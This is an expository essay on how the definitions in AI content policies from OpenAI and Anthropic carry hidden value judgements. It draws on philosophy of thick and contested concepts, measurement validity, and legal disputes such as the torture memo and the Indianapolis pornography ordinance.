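# Value judgements inside the definitions of AI content policies

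## What a definition does in an AI content policy

An AI content policy is a set of rules by which a company limits what people may do with its AI models, or what the models may produce. The rules name things the company wants to prevent, such as harassment, hateful behaviour, violent extremism, surveillance and disinformation. Applying these words to real conversations requires some idea of what they cover. A reviewer has to decide whether a cruel joke between friends is harassment, and software that screens millions of messages has to classify the same joke. People who agree that harassment is wrong may still disagree about the joke. A working definition determines whether it counts, and can therefore settle a moral question where few readers would look for one.

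In philosophy, the extension of a definition is the set of cases it covers. A boundary case is one that some reasonable definitions include and others exclude, such as the joke.

AI content policies are recent. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and the company's other products, begins in February 2021 with a note that customers could not build tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts. Three years later there were enough policies to survey. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) collected those of 30 developers and identified 127 distinct restrictions. Klyman wrote that "developers alone decide what constitutes acceptable use." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 69 of the restrictions, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and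 child harm appeared in 21.

His counts show which words developers used, because he credited a developer with a restriction only where the wording was nearly identical. They cannot show whether two developers meant the same thing by a word, and sometimes the developers plainly did not. Some banned all misinformation, while the Technology Innovation Institute banned only verifiable disinformation spread with intent to harm. A person who repeats a false health claim in good faith breaks the broader ban but not the narrower one.

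### The documents and the people they bind

The usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable use policy, is the document with legal force. Company staff write it, and the company makes it binding by attaching it to its terms of service or a model's licence. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, 2026, covers anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, from a person chatting with Claude to the customers of a business that has built Claude into its own app. Rijo (2026), who compared it with the previous version in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that it is the fifth version since September 2023. Under the 2025 text, Anthropic could restrict an account if it learned of a violation, but now it can do so if it suspects one. This makes the definitions matter more, since a customer can lose access over something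 that only appears to fall within one.

A published policy may not apply to every customer in the same way. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor restrictions by contract for some government customers, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners.

A model specification covers the model's behaviour, and the usage policy covers the customer's. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document but concedes that they do not yet follow it fully and that the public version leaves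 out some internal policy distinctions.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, since superseded, gave every rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody outside the company can override a "root" rule, while context alone can override a "guideline". This ranking can settle a borderline case without a definition. For example, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to generally comply when a user asks to be roasted, because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request. The model therefore doesn't have to decide whether a roast counts as abuse.

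Help-centre articles are harder to classify, because one can be advice and another a rule, and a customer has to read the policy to learn which. In August 2025 Anthropic published an article with concrete examples of forbidden activity in agentic use, meaning tasks that a model carries out largely on its own. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) described the article as guidance "not meant to replace or supersede" the policy. Yet Anthropic now requires products that serve minors to comply with guidelines in a support article.

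Most customers never see the remaining documents. A moderation classifier is a model that labels text or images as violating or not, and a classifier taxonomy lists the categories it can assign. An annotation guideline sets out which category people should choose when they label the classifier's training examples. Safety and engineering staff usually write both documents. Neither is a contract with the customer, but labellers have to choose a category even in borderline cases, so a good deal of the defining happens here.

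### From a moral concern to a restricted answer

OpenAI's rules for teenagers start from a moral concern: "Children and teens deserve special protection." In its principles for users under 18, OpenAI also puts teen safety first, "even when it may conflict with other goals".

The policy then has to name the group it is concerned about, as "teen" or "minor", and set an age boundary, which OpenAI puts at 18. But ChatGPT cannot check a user's age against a birth certificate. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically gives people the teenage version if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reported on November 1 that the tighter limits apply even to a question that "appears harmless". Two people could therefore ask the same question about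 cleaning a hunting rifle and get different treatment because only one account is labelled as a teenager's.

The consequences are harsher for sexual exploitation. OpenAI (2025) said it detects this content with classifiers for text, images and audio, blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and human review. OpenAI blocks what it detects and reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. The user may also lose access to the service.

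A critic can object at any of these steps. Someone may share the concern for teenagers but think 18 is too high for questions about hunting, or accept 18 but object to having a machine guess a person's age.

### Operational definitions

"Under 18" and "estimated to be under 18" are different definitions, and a similar distinction arose in physics. Percy Bridgman, an experimental physicist at Harvard, set out the idea of an operational definition in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Einstein had shown that physicists were calling distant events simultaneous without having asked how anyone would check. To prevent another such surprise, Bridgman proposed that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, length is what you get by laying a rod end to end and counting. An astronomer instead works out the distance to a star from angles and light, and Bridgman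 accepted the odd consequence that the two procedures strictly define two concepts.

In a content policy, an operational definition specifies the observable features or steps used to decide whether a case counts. OpenAI's rule for sorting people into ChatGPT for Teens is an example. It covers a different group from "anyone under 18", because it includes a 20-year-old whom the system mistakes for 16 and misses a 15-year-old who successfully claims to be 30.

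Most philosophers of science have since rejected Bridgman's stronger thesis, that a concept is nothing more than its operations. Under that thesis, "minor" in the age example would simply mean "person whom the system flags", so the system could never flag an adult by mistake. The written definition needs a meaning independent of the procedure so that people can check the procedure against it.

Other kinds of definition serve different purposes. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word, so it can be false. A stipulative definition sets out how a writer will use a word in one text. It cannot be false, but it can mislead readers who keep taking the word in its usual sense. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described persuasive definitions, which change what a word covers while keeping the praise or blame it carries. In his example, a speaker insists that "true"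 culture is imaginative sensitivity and has little to do with wide reading, and so redirects the listener's existing admiration for culture towards that quality.

One sentence in a policy can do several of these jobs at once. A company that stipulates what it will treat as "abusive" may also be giving reviewers a test to apply. The word "abusive" also expresses condemnation of whatever it describes (philosophers call such words thick concepts), so a broad stipulation extends that condemnation to every case it adds, whether or not the drafters meant to persuade anyone.

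### When a value judgement is hidden

A definition can involve a moral choice without concealing it. For a choice between rival definitions to be a hidden value commitment, it has to meet three conditions:

1. The choice changes which cases count.
2. People dispute the choice on moral grounds.
3. The company neither states the choice nor argues for it.

Under the last condition, "stated" means the company has said that it could have drawn the line differently and chose not to. Publishing the definition's wording is not enough, because if it were, no published definition could hide anything. A commitment can also be hidden without bad faith, since a drafter who has never met anyone who would draw the line elsewhere may not realize he has made one.

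If two versions of a definition cover the same cases, they differ only in style. Anthropic's old rules on law enforcement contained so many exceptions that customers sometimes could not tell what the company allowed. In 2025 Anthropic rewrote the rules and said that the permitted and prohibited uses stayed the same. If that is right, the rewrite involved no value commitment. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) likewise presents most of its changes as clarifications. The only way to test such claims is to apply the old and new wording to borderline cases and compare the results.

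Some choices in a definition change which cases a policy covers without raising much moral dispute. For example, Anthropic imposes extra controls where Claude operates lasers "above eye- and skin-safe levels", and where those levels lie is mostly a question for experts on eyes and skin.

A commitment is open if the company states its choice or argues for it. OpenAI's ranking of teen safety above other goals is open, so a parent or free-speech advocate who dislikes it knows what to argue against. Anthropic's new ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" is harder to classify because the policy gives no reason for it. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that the company is examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration, and that the rule does not cover ordinary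 frustration, pushback or model research. The commitment would therefore seem hidden to someone who reads only the policy, but not to someone who has also read the coverage. The fair test is probably whether a person bound by the rule could find the explanation with ordinary effort, so it is important to record where the explanation appears.

Drafting errors and inconsistent enforcement can look like hidden commitments to outsiders. A drafting error occurs when the words cover a case that the writers never meant to cover. Writers who are shown the error will fix the wording, whereas people with a commitment will defend it. With inconsistent enforcement, the definition may be clear, but reviewers or software treat like cases differently. Outsiders have often lacked the information to tell these apart. Klyman noted in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 blog post with the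 same title as his paper, that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

### Under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction"

Anthropic's child safety rules define a minor as "any individual under the age of 18 years old, regardless of jurisdiction". This short, exact definition is a good first test of the three conditions.

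The definition of a minor changes which cases a rule covers. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child sets the line at 18 but makes an exception where national law grants majority earlier. Anthropic also sets it at 18, but "regardless of jurisdiction", which removes that exception. It also means that Anthropic treats an 18-year-old in British Columbia as an adult, although majority comes at 19 there and a rule tied to local law would protect them. The choice of age matters less in practice than it might seem, because Anthropic also forbids sexually explicit content about adults. If the line moved to 16, explicit content about a 17-year-old would often still break a rule. The consequences would differ, however, since Anthropic undertakes to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities and makes no such promise about explicit content involving adults.

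Very few people would defend sexual images of 17-year-olds, and British law sets the age threshold for indecent images at 18 even though the age of consent is 16. There is more moral disagreement about a novelist who writes a love affair between two 17-year-olds, and about whether a company in San Francisco should overrule another country's view of when adulthood begins.

The definition does not meet the last condition, because a choice counts as hidden only if it is both unstated and unargued. Anthropic gives no argument for 18 or for using one age worldwide, but it openly rejects ages set by local law with the phrase "regardless of jurisdiction."

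Using a single age line at 18 to define a minor is defensible. Abusive material crosses borders easily, a company often cannot be sure where a user is, and age is far easier to agree on than maturity. The main objection is that a single line puts a 17-year-old in the same category as a seven-year-old. OpenAI has a separate product for ages 13 to 17 and a stated aim to "treat teens like teens", which shows that a finer division is workable for some purposes. But OpenAI also uses a single line at 18 for sexual exploitation, where the case for one is strongest.

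Besides age, the rule depends on the verb "sexualize". Anthropic forbids users to sexualize minors, including in fiction, but its policy does not define the word. A reviewer judging a coming-of-age novel or a sex-education leaflet still needs a definition, and will have to take one from an internal guideline or make one up. That choice could meet all three conditions.

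## Can a definition of a moral word be neutral?

Someone at Anthropic who sat down to define "sexualize" might hope to write a definition that takes no view of novels about teenage love and simply tells reviewers what to look for. A short argument suggests that she can't:

1. The policy word marks conduct for restriction.
2. People who agree on the facts disagree, for moral reasons, about which cases fall under the word.
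3. An operational definition picks one extension.
4. So the definition takes a side.

Here, a definition takes a side if it classifies the disputed cases as one party would and another would not. The drafter may not have intended this, the side may be the right one, and she can take it openly.

### An artist, a complainer and a counselling budget

The argument is easier to test on well-being, where fewer people have already picked a side. Psychologists have to decide what well-being is before they can measure it, and Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), describes three approaches. Some psychologists treat it as a favourable balance of good feelings over bad, some as a person's satisfaction with her life overall, and some as flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Alexandrova points out that a researcher who measures only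 feelings can never find that a tortured artist is doing well, no matter how eagerly the artist endorses her life. Similarly, a researcher who relies on life-satisfaction questionnaires can never find that a constant complainer is doing well.

Suppose a city offers free counselling to residents whose well-being is low. One resident, an artist, is miserable most days but would not swap her life for any other. Another, a complainer, enjoys most of his days but rates his life poorly whenever anyone asks. Only the artist gets counselling if the council measures feelings, and only the complainer gets it if the council measures life satisfaction. People can agree about what both residents feel and think, and still disagree about which of them is doing badly.

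Alexandrova calls a statement such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" a mixed claim. Researchers can check the correlation, but the definition of one of the terms, "well-being", presupposes a value judgement about what makes a life go well for the person living it. A company that announced a fall in harassment on its service would also be making a mixed claim. Even if its count were accurate, someone who defined harassment differently could deny that harassment had fallen.

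### Restriction and condemnation

Many policy words, such as "abusive", express what Bernard Williams called thick concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, he thought they were both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". People can correctly call an act cruel only if it has certain features, and its cruelty often gives them a reason to do something about it. Thin words such as "wrong" express a judgement with hardly any description. Williams also thought that many thick concepts have a point only within a particular outlook. For example, people who do not share a certain kind of sexual morality have little use for "lewd".

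Persuasive definitions, such as the definition of "culture" in Stevenson's *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), depend on words that both describe and judge. Stevenson suspected that philosophers offered them too. As Leslie Allan summarises the charge, many analyses of the "real" meaning of a moral word covertly use its emotional force to persuade people of the analyst's own views, which then become true by definition.

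A company can answer that it is only stipulating what "abusive" will mean in its policy, as a contract stipulates what "the premises" will mean, and makes no claim about the word's real meaning. Ernest Nagel proposed something similar for science in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He distinguished appraising, in which a scientist endorses an ideal and judges things by it, from estimating, in which she judges only how far a thing has the features the ideal calls for. He wanted science to confine itself to estimating. Alexandrova shows how this would work for the claim that happiness can impede well-being. The researcher would say that if well-being means good functioning across many areas of life, then happiness can impede it. A reader who thinks well-being means something else can still accept this conditional claim.

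This is a good answer for a researcher, because her readers can refuse the "if". But once the council stipulates that low well-being means bad moods, the complainer goes without counselling even if he rejects the stipulation. Replacing the word with a meaningless label shows that persuasion and restriction are separate problems. If the council offered counselling to residents with "low W", nobody could accuse it of redefining well-being, but it would turn the same people away. Similarly, if a company renamed harassment "category 7", its choice of words would no longer condemn anyone, but the customers whose accounts it closed would still lose them. An honestly labelled stipulation is therefore a defence against the charge of persuasion, but it has no bearing on premise 1, which concerns restriction.

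The same distinction answers an objection from the philosophy of language. Väyrynen's *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* describes the standard view that a thick word's evaluation is part of its meaning. The alternative is that speakers convey the evaluation when they use the word, without it being part of the word's meaning. Saying that an act was cruel but in no way bad for being cruel sounds like a contradiction, which favours the standard view. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who reject the morality behind "chaste" and are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, to say that she isn't, or to ask whether she might be. Negating a sentence or turning it into a question normally removes its commitments. The approval that these people want to avoid remains in both cases, so it may not be part of what the sentence literally asserts.

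If the alternative is right, a reviewer could in principle sort images into "lewd" and "not lewd" without the word's meaning committing her to any disapproval. Premise 1 would still hold, because it requires only that the policy require her to remove the lewd ones. It holds even for "minor", which is not a thick word. The "chaste" examples are still awkward for companies, because a company that clears a photograph of being lewd has treated lewdness as a standard worth applying, and a photographer who rejects that standard may not feel cleared.

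### Disagreement among people who share the facts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) why some arguments about words never end. He imagined a championship in a game something like skittles, with no points and no referees. The team that plays best is the champion. One team relies on speed and its supporters think speed matters most, while other supporters prize direction, swerve or spin. A brilliant performance can give a wavering supporter a good reason to change sides. Yet no general principle settles which team is best, because the supporters disagree about what counts as playing well.

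Gallie thought that art, social justice, the Christian life and democracy were all essentially contested concepts. Some people take democracy to mean mainly that a majority can remove its government, some that citizens of every race and sex can reach high office, and some that ordinary people take a continuous part in politics. He listed seven conditions for such a concept. People use it to credit a valued achievement, which has several parts that they can rank differently. What counts as achieving it can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the word. All of them look back to a common exemplar, as many political movements look back to the French Revolution, and their rivalry plausibly helps to sustain the original achievement.

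Well-being meets at least the early conditions of Gallie's account. Good moods, satisfaction and competence all have some merit, and rival theories rank them differently. Policy words fit the account less well, since harassment is not an achievement and nobody tries to live up to a great example of it. One could say that people who argue about harassment are arguing about respect or free expression, which look much more like Gallie's concepts. That seems right for the cruel joke between friends but rather strained for a word like "surveillance". Premise 2 does not require policy words to fit Gallie's account. Gallie needed disputes that no argument could ever resolve, whereas the premise applies to a drafter whenever informed people currently disagree on moral grounds.

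People can still disagree about a decision after giving each meaning of a disputed word its own name. Gallie considered the possibility that the supporters in such a dispute only think they are discussing the same game, and are using one word for several different things. He replied that a common exemplar keeps them on one subject. The counselling scheme suggests a simpler reply that does not need an exemplar. The well-being researchers could use the separate words "cheerfulness" and "satisfaction", and the council could do the same. But the council has only one budget, so residents would still disagree about which of the two should qualify a person for counselling. People would likewise still disagree about whether a company should leave a post up or take it down.

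Other disagreements look moral but are about facts. Two people who argue over whether a health claim is harmful may disagree only about medicine. Facts can also change what people value. Alexandrova gives the example of developmental psychologists, who came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what growing up in institutions did to orphans. So premise 2 has to be checked separately for each word, and it can stop being true of a word as people learn more.

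Premise 2 has a weakness that no reply fully removes. Someone will object to any line, even the one around child sexual abuse material, so if one objector were enough, the premise would hold for every word in every policy. The natural remedy is to count only reasonable objectors, but that requires a judgement about who is reasonable. Anyone who uses the argument against a company should say whose disagreement they are counting and why.

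### Definitions in plain descriptive words

A drafter who accepts the first two premises might still try to write a purely descriptive definition and leave the moral judgement to others. R. M. Hare's work offers some support for this, since he held that the description and the evaluation in a thick word are separate components, and that a speaker can in principle use one without the other. Philippa Foot, who was arguing against Hare, supplied a candidate for the descriptive part of "rude", namely that the act causes offence by indicating lack of respect. If this description picks out exactly the rude acts, a reviewer can apply it without any opinion about rudeness.

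John McDowell doubted that purely descriptive terms can capture how a community uses a moral word. He imagined an outsider who cannot enter into the community's moral outlook, even in imagination. The outsider might memorise every act that members had called lewd and still not know what they would say about the next one, because only someone who grasps the point of the word can see what the acts have in common. If McDowell is right, a descriptive checklist for such a word will always include some acts that the community would excuse and omit others that it would condemn.

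Elstein and Hurka's *From thick to thin* (2009) defends a version of the separation that avoids this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they analyse "distributively just" as meaning that a distribution is good and that certain of its properties, which the word does not specify, make it good. An outsider can understand this analysis and still not be able to pick out the just distributions, because he does not know which properties insiders think make a distribution good. Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "courageous" includes a second evaluation in the description, in which a courageous person accepts harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than that harm. Anyone applying the word therefore has to know which goals are good.

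This preserves the separation, but it helps a drafter very little, because values still determine which cases the word covers. In Anthropic's ban on "needless" cruelty towards its models, "needless" works the same way as "courageous". To apply it, a reviewer needs a view about which purposes would justify the cruelty. The drafter could spare the reviewer that kind of judgement by substituting something countable, for example by defining harassment as three unwanted messages after a request to stop. But choosing that number, and counting messages regardless of their content, is still a value judgement, because it means that a single vicious message is not harassment.

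Social scientists have a vocabulary for this step, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* because they thought researchers there were confusing the things they cared about with their measurements of them. A construct is something researchers cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. They operationalize it by inferring it from things they can observe, such as income. Construct validity is the degree to which the results are meaningful and useful measurements of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, including whether the measure covers everything relevant, whether it agrees with established measures, whether it accidentally picks up something else, and how its use affects people.

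Some disputes about a measure concern only whether it tracks a construct that everyone accepts. In American healthcare, models that select patients for extra help often use the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with the same needs, largely because they had less access to care. Anyone who wants to help the neediest patients has a reason to fix that model, whatever their politics.

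Other disputes are about the construct itself, such as what fairness means. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Critics called this unfair. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that Black and white defendants rated as high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Several researchers then proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides had different ideas of fairness, and that debating in mathematical terms hid the choice between those ideas from the people it affected most.

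Premise 4 follows only for disputes of this second kind. If the city's survey asks residents about their mood only on Monday mornings, even people who think well-being is a matter of mood would object, and the council can improve the survey without taking a side. But it has to take a side on whether mood is the right thing to ask about. According to some research traditions, nobody can validly measure a contested construct until people agree on one understanding of it. Jacobs and Wallach consider this impractical and ask only that researchers state which understanding they are measuring. A company that followed their advice would still take a side, but its customers would know which side it had taken.

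Consistency does not establish validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the framework to language models that judge other models' outputs, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. A moderation model could be reliable, returning the same verdict on the same joke every time, while enforcing an idea of harassment that half its users reject.

The only real way around premise 3 is to avoid giving a single verdict. After a public consultation between 2010 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics adopted a measure of national well-being that includes happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning along with life expectancy and educational achievement. A statistician who publishes such figures side by side can leave readers to weigh them. The city council could do the same in its annual report, but not at the counselling centre, where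 the artist either gets an appointment or doesn't. Content moderation mostly requires the same kind of yes-or-no decision. OpenAI's ranking of rules is a partial exception, because it lets ChatGPT roast a willing user without deciding whether roasts are abuse, but the value judgement is then made in the ranking instead of the definition.

### Borrowed definitions

A company might try to stay neutral by using somebody else's definition. Alexandrova considers several versions of this idea as options for scientists who would rather not make value judgements.

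The first is to follow common usage and study whatever the community calls well-being. But people within a community disagree, and any method for resolving their disagreement favours some of them. Taking the majority view would exclude the artist if most residents thought a good life was a cheerful one. Jacobs and Wallach make a related complaint about an influential paper on algorithmic fairness, which proposed that systems should treat similar people similarly and suggested that the measure of similarity might be the best one available "as agreed upon by society". Jacobs and Wallach thought this phrase obscured how hard it is to choose an understanding of similarity and to test the result.

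Scientists could instead study every theory of well-being and report separate results for each. Psychology currently has three main ones, but Alexandrova notes that people have also understood well-being as knowledge of God and as a meditative state. Nobody can test them all, and choosing a shortlist means judging which theories are plausible.

Relying on experts does not make a definition neutral. Alexandrova argues that philosophers or elected officials cannot settle all the values in advance and leave scientists to supply the facts, because some value questions arise during the research. A researcher who has adopted a definition of child well-being still has to decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy, and an economist who equates well-being with satisfied preferences has to decide which preferences to trust. She also thinks that scientists acquire real knowledge about values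 through their work. That knowledge is a reason to listen to them, and it makes their choices better informed, though still not neutral.

Deferring to law similarly means choosing whose law to follow and for which purpose. Borrowing a definition can still be sensible, because a council that adopts the national statisticians' measure will find it harder to adjust the definition whenever the counselling budget runs short, and residents may trust the definition more for that reason. But they would be trusting whoever chose it, and the artist would have just as much reason to ask why she had lost out.

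### Which definitions take sides

A sceptic may object that this argument proves too much. Jacobs and Wallach point out that even measuring height involves choices, such as whether to count hair and shoes, and whether to record the standing or sitting height of a person who uses a wheelchair. The sceptic could then say that if measuring height involves value judgements, it is not surprising that a content policy does too.

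Few people object on moral grounds to a medical record that defines standing height as height without shoes. The same definition becomes contentious when a designer uses standing height to set the height of a kitchen counter, because a wheelchair user may then be unable to reach it. Whether a definition is neutral therefore depends on how people use it as well as on its wording. A category that is harmless in a research dataset may become contested when a company uses it to close accounts.

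Saying that values are everywhere also lumps different things together. Alexandrova separates mixed claims from other ways values enter science, such as the choice of what to study, the ethical limits on experiments and how much evidence scientists demand before accepting a result. A company makes similar choices when it decides whether to police harassment and how sure it must be before acting. Those choices may deserve criticism, but they are not part of the definition of harassment.

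The argument also doesn't apply to some definitions of morally loaded words, because the rival views agree about the cases. Alexandrova's example is measures of child well-being, which at their best pick out conditions that help children to grow up happier, healthier and better connected to other people. All the main theories of well-being value those conditions, though she adds that this is "the hope". She contrasts these measures with measures of national well-being, citing a 2010 study in which Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. On those findings, whether economic growth counted as making citizens better off would depend on which measure their government chose. In 2023, however, Kahneman and two other researchers revised the result for emotional well-being and found that, for most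 people, happiness kept rising with income. The choice of measure therefore matters less for income than it seemed to in 2010, though the two measures still give different results for the artist.

This suggests that a definition can be neutral on some cases and not on others. The argument applies where informed people disagree on moral grounds about a case and the company has to act on it. It does not apply where the rival definitions sort the cases alike, where the dispute is about facts or about a poor proxy for something everyone wants to measure, or where the label has no consequences for anyone. Most contested policy words cover cases of both sorts. Any serviceable definition of harassment includes repeated death threats, so a drafter who includes them takes no side between the serious candidates, but she does take a side when she decides whether to include the cruel joke. Similarly,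 every definition of "sexualize" that a company would consider covers an explicit story about a seven-year-old, but only some cover the love affair between two 17-year-olds.

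## What law has learned from disputes over definitions

Legislators and judges face the same problem as drafters of content policies. In *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach* (1935), Felix Cohen, a lawyer at the US Department of the Interior, described how legal concepts conceal choices. In one of his examples, New York's highest court had to decide whether a plaintiff could sue a Pennsylvania coal company in New York. The judges asked where the company was, and found that it was in New York because it ran a sales office there. Cohen objected that nobody can observe where a corporation is, because nobody has ever seen one. The judges could have asked whether it was fairer to make companies defend lawsuits far from home or to make plaintiffs travel. They in effect answered that question without looking at any evidence on it.

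Cohen made a similar complaint about trade names. Courts protected a trade name because it was valuable property, although much of its value came from the courts' protection. He thought judges could keep using words like "property", but he wanted them to work out how applying the word would affect people and to defend that result. A judge who skips this step still makes a value judgement, but without stating it.

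### Pain like that of organ failure

American law makes torture abroad a crime and defines it as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering". On August 1, 2002, Justice Department lawyers told the White House that physical pain was "severe" only if it matched the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". John Yoo drafted most of the memorandum, and Jay Bybee, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel, signed it. Bybee signed another memorandum the same day that approved the CIA's interrogation techniques "method by method", according to the Los Angeles Times' *New ’02 torture memo disclosed*. The techniques included waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning but was not torture on the lawyers' reading.

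The reference to organ failure came from laws on health benefits. Congress had defined a medical emergency as a condition with symptoms, possibly including severe pain, so acute that a sensible person would expect serious harm to someone's health, bodily functions or organs without prompt treatment. The legal philosopher Waldron (2004) pointed out in *Torture and Positive Law* that this defines an emergency, not severe pain. The definition also concerns what might happen without treatment, whereas Bybee used organ damage to measure the pain itself, even though a toothache can be severe without threatening any organ.

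Waldron also doubted that anyone should operationalize "severe" at all. He compared it to "excessive" and "unreasonable" in the US Constitution, which require a judgement as well as a measurement. He asked who had a legitimate interest in a precise line. A driver can reasonably want to know the exact speed limit, but a husband has no legitimate interest in knowing how far he can push his wife around before it counts as domestic violence, because he shouldn't be pushing her at all. Waldron thought that Bybee's line rested on a similar assumption, that officials could treat prisoners cruelly as long as they stopped short of torture.

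The officials' position has some merit. The statute carried penalties of up to 20 years in prison, or death if a prisoner died, and people facing such penalties can fairly ask what the law forbids. The Reagan administration had already proposed to reserve the word "torture" for extreme practices. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights held that British interrogators in Northern Ireland had not committed torture when they hooded prisoners, deprived them of sleep and forced them into stress positions. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice asked what word would be left for tearing out fingernails if these methods counted. Waldron replied that an interrogator who sets dogs on a prisoner has had plenty of warning, and that the European Court's distinction did not leave British interrogators free to use their methods. The court found those methods inhuman and degrading, and the European Convention bans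 such treatment as absolutely as it bans torture.

Jeremy Bentham had dealt with Fitzmaurice's problem differently two centuries earlier. As Waldron describes it, Bentham defined torture so broadly that it covered a nurse who pinches a child until he puts down something he shouldn't be playing with. Calling an act torture therefore did not settle whether it was wrong, and people could argue openly about which cases were justified. A content policy could similarly define harassment broadly and then list the kinds it allows.

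The memorandum stayed secret until someone leaked it in June 2004. Harold Koh, the dean of Yale Law School, called it "perhaps the most clearly erroneous legal opinion I have ever read", as quoted in *Waterboarding and the Legacy of the Bybee-Yoo Torture and Power Memorandum* (2013). *“Torture Lite,” “Full Bodied” Torture, and the Insulation of Legal Conscience* recounts that the Justice Department published a new memorandum on December 30, 2004, to replace the old one. Its lawyers dropped the comparison with organ failure, but they added in a footnote that, under the new standards, they would still reach the same conclusions as in the office's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees, so the list of approved techniques did not change.

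### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, offered a way to decide how precise a law should be in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Officials who write a rule work out what the law requires before anyone acts, while those who write a standard leave that work to whoever judges the case afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but it is easier for people to predict its results and for courts to apply it.

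Rules therefore suit common situations, and standards suit rare ones. Suppose a rule costs $100,000 more to write than a standard and saves $5 each time someone applies it. The rule becomes cheaper after 20,000 cases. A town's courts might take decades to hear that many, but software that screens millions of messages a day would reach that number within an hour. This is a large part of why AI companies turn words like "harassment" into lists of observable features. Kaplow also denied that rules have to be crude, since drafters can include any exception they think of in advance.

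A rule that is easy to predict also helps people who want to do as much as they can without breaking it. If a company defined harassment as three unwanted messages after a request to stop, a harasser could send two and open a new account. Waldron's husband would benefit from a precise rule in the same way. Companies therefore have reason to keep some of their rules vague, although this also leaves honest customers unsure what is allowed.

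### Subordination as a test for pornography

In 1984 the city of Indianapolis defined pornography as "the graphic sexually explicit subordination of women, whether in pictures or in words". A work also had to have at least one of six features, such as presenting women as enjoying rape or humiliation, or showing them in positions of servility or display. American obscenity law covers works that offend community standards, appeal to an unhealthy interest in sex and lack serious value. The city deliberately left out all three tests. Catharine MacKinnon, a legal scholar who helped to draft the ordinance, asked why a work's other value should matter if a woman is subjected. In her view, pornography harmed women's equality, and whether it offended the community was irrelevant.

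Booksellers, publishers and readers sued, and a federal appeals court struck the ordinance down. Writing for the court in *American Booksellers Association, Inc. v. Hudnut*, Easterbrook (1985) accepted the city's premises that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it and that women's subordinate status leads to lower pay, battery and rape. He explained in a footnote that the studies conflicted and that judges must defer to legislators on such disputed facts. He objected to the definition, under which two equally explicit films would be treated differently depending on whether they showed women as equals or as submissive. "This is thought control," he wrote. He reasoned that if pornography does its harm by changing how people see women, it works as speech does, and the US Constitution bars the government from choosing between viewpoints.

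Feminists filed arguments on both sides. Supporters of the ordinance said it would help stop men from viewing women as sexual objects, which they thought led to discrimination at work and violence elsewhere. Nan Hunter and Sylvia Law wrote the *Brief Amici Curiae of Feminist Anti-Censorship Taskforce, et al.* partly to show how many feminists disagreed. According to the abstract published by NCJRS, the US Justice Department's research library, they objected that "subordination" was vague and that the ordinance treated women as too fragile to accept or reject sexual material for themselves. Other opponents noted that much radical feminist writing was explicit enough to fall under the ban.

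The US Supreme Court affirmed the decision in February 1986 without a full opinion, as EBSCO's *American Booksellers Association, Inc. v. Hudnut* (2023) notes. Canada's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *R v Butler* (1992), interpreting obscenity to include degrading or dehumanizing sexual material because of the harm such material could do to women. Two months later the Toronto police raided a gay bookshop that sold a lesbian magazine, and a court convicted the shop. The American opponents had feared this kind of result, though supporters could blame the police and the judge rather than the definition.

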